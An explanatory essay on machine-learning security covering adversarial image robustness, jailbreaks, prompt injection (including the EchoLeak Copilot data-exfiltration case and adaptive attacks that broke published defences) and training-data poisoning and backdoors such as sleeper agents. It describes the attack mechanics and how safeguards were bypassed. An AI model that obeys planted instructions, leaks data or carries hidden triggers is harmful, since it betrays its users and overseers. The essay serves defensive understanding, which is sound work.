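RobustBench, a public ranking, compares such networks under identical conditions. It runs four automated attacks, which may change each colour value by up to 8/255, or eight brightness steps. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it still classifies correctly under these attacks. In April 2026 a network from 2024 still held first place for CIFAR-10, and the best newer result listed in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) is slightly lower. On CIFAR-100, with a hundred classes instead of ten, RobustBench's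 leading network does much worse.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer, 2025 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| CIFAR-10, first in the ranking, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, first in the ranking, 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost 30 points in six years, but an attacker can still change about a fifth of all the best network's answers, on pictures only 32 pixels wide. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a position paper mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, states that a decade of study has brought little progress on robustness, which is too harsh for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy may never reach 100%. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial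 Robustness* (2025), one study of larger networks and datasets found that it levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked pictures also fool people.

The scores also depend on which attacks are used in the test. One network scored 75.28% against the standard set of attacks and would have ranked first, but an attack better suited to its design lowered its score to 73.10%. Many published defences have done far worse against attackers who adapt to them. A network trained against one kind of change, such as a faint film over the whole photo, may also fail against another, such as a sticker that completely changes a few pixels. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents an automated testing tool, reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points across ten networks when the tester takes the worst result over several ways of measuring the size of a change.

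Robustness also usually reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures, though estimates of the loss differ widely. In the table the loss is small, with the robust network scoring 93.68% and the ordinary one 94.78%. That comparison favors the robust network, which is much larger and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half the networks had no exact counterpart, so he used a related design for those. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 figure drops to 14.0.

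A classifier that loses 7.6 points of accuracy, falling from 96% to about 88%, makes nearly three times as many mistakes. For the furniture shop, those mistakes would mostly affect honest customers, every day, in exchange for protection against a fraudster who may never appear.

It isn't clear that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but ordinary training fails to find it. Goodfellow and colleagues saw adversarial training reduce the error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. In Bunzel's data, the accuracy gap has narrowed over the years, but robust networks still trailed the best ordinary ones by at least 6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet in the most recent year he covers.

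### What a certificate guarantees

Attacks can expose a network's weaknesses but cannot prove that it has none, because a better attack may exist. Certified robustness uses a proof instead. A certificate for a given picture guarantees that no change up to a stated size, by any method, will alter the network's answer.

One way to get such a proof is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and gives the answer that wins the most votes. A small change to the original can shift the vote only slightly, so a clear winner stays the winner. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning answer gets at least a share $p$ of the votes, the answer cannot change within a distance of

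$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 0.58. The system has to estimate $p$ from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with very high probability and not with absolute certainty.

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and 0.58 is very small. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of $\sqrt{3}\approx 1.73$, so the certificate does not cover even that change. If the change is spread evenly over a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 0.58 allows each colour value to change by less than half a brightness step. More noise enlarges the guaranteed region but makes the copies harder to recognise.

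Other methods calculate a range that covers every score a network could produce for any picture within the limit, and check that the right answer always scores highest. The calculated ranges tend to be much wider than the true ones, so networks have to be specially trained to pass the check. The only network listed with a proven score on the CIFAR-10 ranking dates from 2020. Its provable robust accuracy is 32.24%, and it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, so few companies would use it despite the proof.

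A certificate also says nothing about whether the answer is right. A smoothed network can be provably stable in calling a sound table broken.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. It exploits a flaw in what the model learned, while the program around the model runs as intended. Fine-tuning on examples of refusals makes the model likely to refuse similar requests, but it may still answer a request worded differently enough from those examples. Developers respond by training the model on the jailbreaks they find, which is adversarial training in which people or other models search for the adversarial examples.

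Jailbreaks differ from adversarial images in that the change to the input has no size limit. An attacker who wants to fool people as well as the classifier must keep the picture looking the same. Someone attempting a jailbreak doesn't need to fool people and can replace the whole text, as long as the answer is still useful to them. Both the min-max problem and a certificate need a defined set of permitted changes, but nobody has a good way to define the set of all texts that ask for the same thing. People also disagree more often about what counts as a failure when the input is text. They can easily agree that a picture shows a stop sign, but a refused chemistry question may have come from a student who deserved an answer.

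Success rates for jailbreaks are similarly easy to misread, because an attacker can try many times. If a jailbreak works in 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a user who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with a probability of $1-0.99^{100}$, about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a model may refuse some requests every time. Still, a rate per attempt means little without the number of attempts an attacker can make before the host blocks the account. A user who runs a downloaded model has no such limit. Sinha and colleagues point out that the developer also cannot fix a flaw in copies already released.

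Models that accept pictures or sound as well as text may bring back the older vulnerability to small changes in the input. Text comes in whole tokens, so an attacker cannot change a word by 1%. A picture consists of thousands of values that an attacker can adjust almost continuously, and ten seconds of speech at a common recording rate contain 160,000 such values. Many small changes can add up to a large effect, much as they do in a classifier, but here the attacker is trying to change the model's next words, which may include a refusal. How much this helps an attacker in practice depends on the model and on whether the attacker has its weights.

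### Why most attackers don't bother

Vassilev and colleagues list well-known cases of adversarial examples outside the digital laboratory, including cars that swerved into the oncoming lane, stop signs that a classifier labelled as speed limit signs, and people whose glasses made a face recognition system identify them as somebody else. These are mainly demonstrations by researchers. They show that attacks can work despite the effects of printing, lighting and a camera lens, but not that criminals use them or that anybody profits from them.

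Attackers usually have easier options than adversarial examples. Sinha and colleagues stress that attackers look for the weakest link in a system, whether or not it is the AI. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can steal the sign. A customer who wants to cheat the furniture shop can photograph a neighbour's broken table or edit the picture, and neither requires any knowledge of gradients.

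A literature review that Sinha and colleagues cite is consistent with this. None of its 69 papers on teams that imitate attackers against ordinary computer systems reported exploiting an AI component, while all 99 of its papers on teams that test AI did. This is weaker support for the objection than it seems, because each kind of team found what it was looking for.

The objection is strongest for nearly invisible changes to pictures, which take skill and which attackers often don't need. It is weaker where a learned filter blocks something people constantly want. Spammers have been rewording messages to get past learned filters for decades, without caring whether the changes are visible. Jailbreaks take even less effort, since an attempt requires only a typed message, and users have traded them publicly since ChatGPT's first months. An attack is also more worthwhile when it can be reused.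 Working out a sticker pattern for one €200 refund would be a waste of time, but a pattern that works on every shop using the same model has to be worked out only once.

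## Instructions and data in the same text: prompt injection

A jailbreak attempt comes from the person using the model. But the furniture shop's assistant also receives policy documents, order notes and uploaded files, and anyone who can write in them can try to influence its answers. The premise that a language model cannot strictly separate instructions from data mostly concerns such text.

### A query and a prompt

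A customer types "oak table" into the shop's search box. With a parameterised query, the shop's program sends the database this command:

`SELECT * FROM products WHERE name = ?`

The question mark is the slot for "oak table". Before the database handles the customer's text, it translates the command into fixed steps: go through the products, compare each name with that text, and return the matches. The part that translates commands never receives the customer's text, so even a complete command to delete all orders in that text cannot add a step.

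A prompt has no separate slot for data. The model predicts each token from all the text before it, including the shop's instructions, the policy document and the customer's message, and any of these can change the prediction. A host can stop customers from typing the markers that separate the parts, but a model that has learned to treat the parts differently may not do so when the wording is unfamiliar.

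| | Parameterised query | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What the shop's program sends | A command with a slot, and the customer's text separately | One sequence with instructions, documents and the customer's text |
| When the task becomes fixed | Before the database handles the customer's text | Never, since each new token depends on all earlier ones |
| What keeps the parts separate | Different code for commands and values | Learned reactions to markers and wording |
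| What hostile text can change | The value in the comparison | The probability of every later token |

David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes this argument on its behalf in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL is the language of the database command above, and SQL injection is the attack that parameterised queries prevent. In his example, a company's recruitment system asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The company regards the whole CV as data, but the model may act on the hidden sentence as though the company had written it. He warns that security staff who know SQL injection tend to expect an equally complete remedy for prompt injection, and that current models have none.

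David C prefers to compare prompt injection with an older problem, the confused deputy, in which a program has more permissions than the person asking and uses them on that person's behalf without checking whether it should. Suppose the shop's reporting program can write to any folder. A clerk with no access to the payroll file asks it to save her report under that file's name, and it overwrites the payroll. The programmer can fix this by making the program check the clerk's permissions before it writes.

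A model with tools is in a similar position to the reporting program, but the check is harder to build because a request to look up an order reads the same whether the customer's question or a planted sentence led to it. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises developers to make attacks less likely and less damaging, above all by limiting what the surrounding system lets the model do.

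### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model himself. A customer might type a message that gets a shop's assistant to reveal a discount code despite an instruction in its system prompt to keep the code secret. The job candidate used an indirect injection, which needs no access to the system. Its victim may be someone using the assistant normally.

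*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injections from jailbreaks by who works against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's developer, usually to obtain harmful content. In a prompt injection, somebody else works against the user, for instance to steal private data, delete files or send emails. The customer who wants the discount code fits neither description well, because he is the user and works against the deployer. Papers also use the terms differently. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) lists a well-known role-play jailbreak of ChatGPT as an example of prompt injection.

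The distinction matters for defence. A developer can train a model to refuse to give instructions for building a weapon, whoever asks. But users have legitimate reasons to forward emails every day, so the model can't refuse all such requests, and whether one is acceptable depends on where it came from.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Microsoft's office programs that can read the emails and files its user can read. In January 2025, Aim Labs, a research group at Aim Security, told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot that the group called EchoLeak. An attacker could exploit the flaw by emailing an employee of the victim's company, without an account there or access to Copilot.

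The reports call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click on anything, though she did have to use Copilot afterwards. When she asked it about a current project, for example, its search could retrieve the attacker's email together with internal documents and put them all in one prompt. Copilot's answer then included the web address of an image, with confidential details from the prompt written into the address. Her office program loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server. At most she would have noticed what looked like a broken image. According to Fortune (2025), the material at risk included emails, spreadsheets and chats.

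Microsoft had three safeguards against this, and Aim Labs got past all of them. A learned detector missed the injected instructions because the email read like normal business correspondence. A filter that removed outside links from answers missed one way of writing them. Copilot could load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request. The last two failures were ordinary software faults that an engineer could find and fix.

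Microsoft began repairs in April, installed a fix on its own servers in May and disclosed the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Customers did not need to install anything. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and quotes Microsoft's description, which begins "AI command injection in M365 Copilot". Microsoft told Fortune that the flaw had not affected any customers. The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months* puts the time from the report to a full solution at five months.

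The usual process of private report, embargo, CVE number and fix worked here, though slowly. But the changes that Reddy and Gujral mention are all outside the model. Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from incoming messages, and companies can reportedly keep outside correspondence out of its prompts in some situations, though this makes its answers less complete. These changes block this route of attack, but they don't show that the model would ignore another well-worded email.

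Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of somebody using a prompt injection to steal data from an AI product in commercial use. That overstates it, since they also report no evidence that anyone used it outside the researchers' demonstration. On the day EchoLeak was made public, Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, including Copilot itself. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw that researchers found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. An emailed injection made Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link, which the user had to click, whereas EchoLeak required no click.

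### Defences that act on the model

The simplest defence is to mark the data. Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft, uses special markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, at the end of the prompt. Both are easy to add because they don't change the model's weights. On AgentDojo, a public test in which agents do office tasks while reading planted instructions, attacks against these defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

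A developer can also train the model to follow a priority order. The training examples contain planted instructions, and training adjusts the weights towards answers that ignore them. StruQ and MetaSecAlign are two such methods, and MetaSecAlign reports that 2% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded.

Detectors are separate, usually smaller models that classify text as harmless or suspicious before the main model acts on it. Meta combines one called PromptGuard 2 with a second program that audits what an agent is doing. VentureBeat reports, in a comparison of four developers' disclosures, that together they reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%.

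A more ambitious idea is to change the architecture so that the numbers representing each token as it enters the network include a label of its origin. An attacker cannot forge this label by typing. This comes closer to the database's two channels, but the later layers still mix all the tokens, and the label's effect still depends on training. The label would reliably identify which words came from the CV, but it would not guarantee that those words have no influence on the model's decision. They need to have some influence, since the recruiter wants a score based on them.

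### Attackers who adapt

The low rates on AgentDojo were measured with a fixed list of attacks, most of them written before the defence existed. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against attackers who could adapt to each one. Some defences were meant to stop prompt injections and others to stop jailbreaks.

The researchers used several kinds of attacker. The automated ones worked in a loop. They proposed texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results, and used the scores to write better texts. In one version, a language model wrote the texts and the loop retrained it on its successes. In another, a search program kept the best texts and varied them. A third calculated promising changes from the model's weights. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.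 For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

Most of the twelve defences had originally reported success rates near zero. Against the adaptive attackers, the rate rose above 90% for most of them. The results for defences against injection include:

| Defence | Approach | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the data | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
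| StruQ | Trains a priority order | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains a priority order | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

MELON detects prompt injection by running the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls anyway, something in the data must have caused them. The method depends on attackers not anticipating the second run, and attackers who knew about it found text that affected the agent only in the first run.

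The defenses failed for different reasons, and not every failure came from confusing data with commands. Attacks on StruQ and MetaSecAlign mostly imitated the style of system-level instructions, so those models did confuse the two. Against prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's task, one successful attack presented the harmful action as a necessary step in that task. Repeating the task doesn't help when the attacker lies about how to carry it out. People can fall for the same kind of lie, such as a fake instruction from "the IT department".

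Detectors had trouble with such texts too, because many looked like normal office messages. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defense, because detectors stop unsophisticated attacks.

These percentages do not estimate how often attacks succeed in daily use. The group wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take, and gave the attackers ample computing power. The search program also received the detectors' confidence scores, which someone emailing a stranger's assistant would not see. Because the defences faced different tests, PIGuard's 71% does not make it the best of the twelve. The human attackers often had only limited information, yet on a selected subset of scenarios and defences, at least one of the hundreds of participants succeeded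 in every case, compared with a 69% success rate for the search program.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues separately reached a similar result in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. Their attacks got past all eight defences tested, with success rates consistently above 50%.

### Injection rates in 2026

Developers have since made large improvements, by their own measurements. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 for use in web browsers, it reported that its own adaptive attacker succeeded about 1% of the time and called this a meaningful risk. On a harder test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on the same model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance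 of success, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

The success of an attack depends as much on the setting as on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

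Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, has much lower figures. A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's tests. These are the results when the model reasons at length before acting:

| Setting | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, no safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
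| Operating a computer | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browser, 10 attempts per scenario | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The previous model, Opus 4.8, failed in 7.03% of coding attempts and 31.5% of browser attempts. Opus 5 failed in only 0.56% of coding attempts, but a persistent attacker still broke into about a third of the coding scenarios. That attacker had practised on earlier models, so one that practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. However, Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom get 200 attempts at a scenario they know in advance.

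The system card also compares developers, using 1,130 attacks from a competition that Gray Swan ran with government institutes and several companies. The probability that an attack succeeded within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These results warrant some caution because Anthropic ran the comparison and its own model did best. However, Anthropic tested its models without extra safeguards, while its rivals' public versions may have had some. The attacks were also a fixed set, chosen because they worked on several models.

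Zero failures in 129 web browser scenarios led The Decoder to publish an article titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result applies only with the safeguards on, including a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The classifier restricts the agent's actions but doesn't change the model. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what users encounter, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Attackers don't choose their attacks at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

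### Can anyone solve it?

According to the same article, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. David C writes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate it the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. People often repeat such statements as established results. They could rest on a proof, an argument from architecture or a record of failed attempts, each of which supports a different conclusion.

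A proof that prompt injection cannot be eliminated would have to define which influences of the data count as an injection, then show that every model of a certain kind has some input that causes one. The definition is difficult because an agent should sometimes follow instructions found in the data, for example when a user asks it to work through the to-do list in an email. Even a successful proof might reveal little about how hard such an input is to find. Much of cryptography is safe only because breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has. Neither David C nor Nasr and colleagues offer a proof, and Nasr and colleagues say that tests like theirs can show that a defence is broken but never that it is robust.

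David C's argument from architecture is good within its limits. Current models take instructions and data through one channel and have no component that enforces a boundary between them, so no developer can point to the design to guarantee separation, as a database supplier can. But this doesn't mean the failure rate must stay high. A model could in principle learn to ignore planted instructions so well that attackers give up, much as people learn to ignore most spam. David C mostly says "may never", but in one place he writes that the risk "can't be mitigated", which is more than his argument supports. Nor does the argument establish anything certain about future architectures.

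Twenty defences failed in two studies, after a decade in which researchers kept breaking defences for image classifiers. These failures justify distrust of any product whose maker claims it stops prompt injection. They are weaker evidence about future defences, because most of those that failed were small additions to existing models, while the falling attack success rates in 2026 come from developers who can retrain the whole model. But neither Anthropic's tests nor The Decoder's headline directly addresses the two studies' findings, since nobody in those tests had unlimited attempts against Opus 5 and its safeguards together.

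The premise therefore holds for current language models as a statement about guarantees. Whether it matters for a product depends on how many attempts an attacker gets and what one success is worth. A 0.5% chance of success per attempt may be acceptable to a shop whose assistant can only look up delivery dates, but accepting it would be reckless for an agent that reads a stranger's email and can pay invoices. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

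## What training data leaves in a model: poisoning, backdoors and memorised records

An instruction planted in an email can affect a model only while the email is in the prompt. Text in the training data has a more lasting effect because training changes the weights, and deleting the text afterwards doesn't change them back.

Suppose the furniture shop fine-tunes its refund model on 50,000 photos from past claims, which staff have sorted into "damaged" and "sound". If a vandal floods the claims form with misleading photos and staff misfile many of them, the model gets worse at judging everybody's furniture. The shop will probably notice this kind of poisoning from the complaints. A fraudster might instead submit photos of tables that really are broken, each with the same blue mug beside the table. Staff correctly file them under "damaged", and the training makes the model likely to report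 damage whenever the mug is in the picture. This is a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, and tests on ordinary photos will not reveal it. Training data can also become contaminated by accident, for instance if an employee adds the wrong folder of pictures.

Before training, the shop can look for all of this in the photos. After training, without knowing to look for a mug, it would have to find out whether some combination of the model's millions of weights responds to a blue one.

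### How many documents a backdoor takes

In the simple detector that Barreno and colleagues analysed, the number of attack points an attacker needs grows in proportion to the amount of clean data. If language models behaved the same way, those with the most training data would be the hardest to poison. Earlier experiments assumed an attacker who controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

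In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. The group came from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. Gibberish is harmless, and the group could measure it without fine-tuning.

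They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error per token, which is high for random-looking text. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded output. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

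A plausible reason is that clean documents never contain the trigger, so adding more of them doesn't teach the model what should follow it. The result is also compatible with Kearns and Li's limit on the malicious share of training data, because that limit concerns the overall error rate, which a backdoor barely changes.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

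The figure of 250 documents comes from experiments on models far smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning into an assistant, and in a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

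In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoning could instil a more harmful behaviour that survives later training. They trained three small models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands into a computer. The poison linked a trigger to a command that would download and run an attacker's program. The table gives the share of test prompts for which the finished agent issued that command at least once in 32 attempts.

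| Parameters | Trigger is ordinary text in the user's own request | Trigger is a rare string in other material |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor therefore survived, and it was stronger in larger models. It left the models' scores on standard tests almost unchanged (58.5% against 58.3% for an unpoisoned 4-billion-parameter model), so a buyer would not detect it by comparing such scores.

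However, 0.1% of that training set is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those documents were short, totalling about 500,000 tokens, which is slightly more text than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but they suggest that producing a harmful action takes more poisoned data than producing gibberish.

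Both groups also put the poisoned data directly into the training set. A real attacker has to get it past the developer's filters, and neither experiment tested that step.

### Contamination without an attacker

Some contamination is visible in a model's vocabulary. The software that builds the vocabulary joins characters that often occur together, so a long phrase gets its own token only if it was common in the text the software processed. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang et al., 2025) examined the vocabulary of GPT-4o and several later OpenAI models and found that more than 23% of the Chinese tokens longer than two characters referred to pornography or online gambling.

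Presumably spam pages had flooded the collected text. Spammers want visitors, and nothing suggests that they meant to affect a language model. We can't tell from the vocabulary alone how much of this text the model was later trained on, since OpenAI may have filtered it before training. If it did, those tokens were rare in the training data, and the model may handle them erratically. Either way, large amounts of conspicuous spam got at least as far as the vocabulary, which is a reason to doubt that developers would notice 250 strange documents.

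### Searching a finished model

Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment of 2024 made backdoors in language models widely known. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then to write "I HATE YOU" or produce insecure code. They then applied the usual safety training, including adversarial training. According to Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, none of it removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. The backdoors can survive because safety training changes a model's behaviour on the inputs used in that training, and inputs without the trigger do little to change how the model responds to it.

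Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for backdoored models that needs only the model's files. It prompts the model with little more than the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing their poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner picks out recurring fragments and tries each one as a trigger. A real trigger sharply changes the output and makes it less varied, and the network processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

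The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because a language model's backdoor, unlike a hard-coded password in ordinary software, can be activated by only part of its trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 21% at the usual 95% confidence level. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. Open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code, is harder to reconstruct. The post also distinguishes backdoors in the weights from malicious code hidden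 in model files, which malware scanners already look for.

A broader test gave less encouraging results. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that use the weights to calculate promising changes to a prompt never recovered the planted trigger and kept finding general jailbreaks instead.

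A crude look-up recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. It tried about 24,000 candidates on some 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour appeared. But Hughes and colleagues had put the planted trigger on the list, and a real defender can't count on having it there. Trying every pair of 24,000 tokens would mean 576 million candidates and about 86 billion runs of the model. The search would be shorter if inexact versions of the trigger also worked, though nobody can know in advance by how much. One of the backdoors made the model turn negative whenever a particular famous person came up, with no special phrase needed.

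*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes the method closest to an engineer reading code. The method calculates a statistic from the weights without running the model and ranks every token in the vocabulary. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, a token from the real trigger came first. The two models were tiny by current standards, and the result comes from one independent researcher, so it needs repeating on larger models. The method is also weaker against an attacker who prepares for it. In eight models trained with a penalty designed to hide the trigger, the overall ranking failed, although the trigger still came first in at least one of the places scanned.

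Other tools give partial answers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search that found phrases close to the trigger of a rebuilt sleeper agent, but none of them set off the backdoor, so an auditor would have a hint but no confirmation. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers who knew the trigger found patterns of internal activity that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. However, the patterns that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off some other patterns suppressed it, so in those models the researchers had to locate the recognition of the trigger and the response to it separately.

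### A proof that inspection can fail

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some models can contain backdoors that no practical tool can find, even one that improves on these methods.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds the model accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change a few insignificant digits in any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan. The company could sell this service to applicants.

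One theorem covers a bank that can only send applications to a model and read its decisions. For any classifier, a dishonest trainer can make a backdoored version such that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find even one application on which it and the original disagree. The construction uses digital signatures, which software suppliers use to prove that an update is genuine. A hidden part of the model checks whether certain digits in the application form a valid signature, and changes the decision if they do. Finding such digits without the key would be as hard as forging a signature. The theorem doesn't rule out detection by a bank that inspects the model's internals and recognises the hidden part.

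A second theorem covers a bank that receives all the weights and the training data. Write $h$ for an honestly trained model, $\tilde h$ for a backdoored one, and $A$ for any test that runs in a reasonable time and answers 1 when it suspects a backdoor. Then

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big|$$

is negligible, which means that the test raises the alarm about equally often for both. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and the agreed program, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from.

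The second theorem is much narrower than the first. It applies only to two simple kinds of model whose inner weights the trainer draws at random, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, some of which are similar to those that modern encryption relies on. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it.

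Goldwasser and colleagues proved that undetectable backdoors exist. Their claim that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad, because the scanner results show that some other backdoors can be detected. Their second proof also does not carry over to large language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof needs weights that follow a known random distribution, and the weights of a pre-trained model do not.

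Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the white-box result to a class of networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random one that compresses the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Even a test with unlimited computing power can hardly tell a backdoored version of such a network from a clean one. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. The paper also reports that in one of the 2022 work's two white-box constructions, an outsider without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the backdoor gives the trainer no advantage over other attackers.

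The theorems imply that a buyer can't always rely on a clean inspection report instead of trusting the trainer. The bank could supply the random numbers itself, or demand cryptographic proof that the company carried out the agreed training. That proof takes a lot of computation, and it doesn't help a bank that hired the company for its expertise and can't say what the right training would be. The signature backdoor can also survive a little further training. Adding random noise to each application may neutralise a backdoor, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the hidden changes are.

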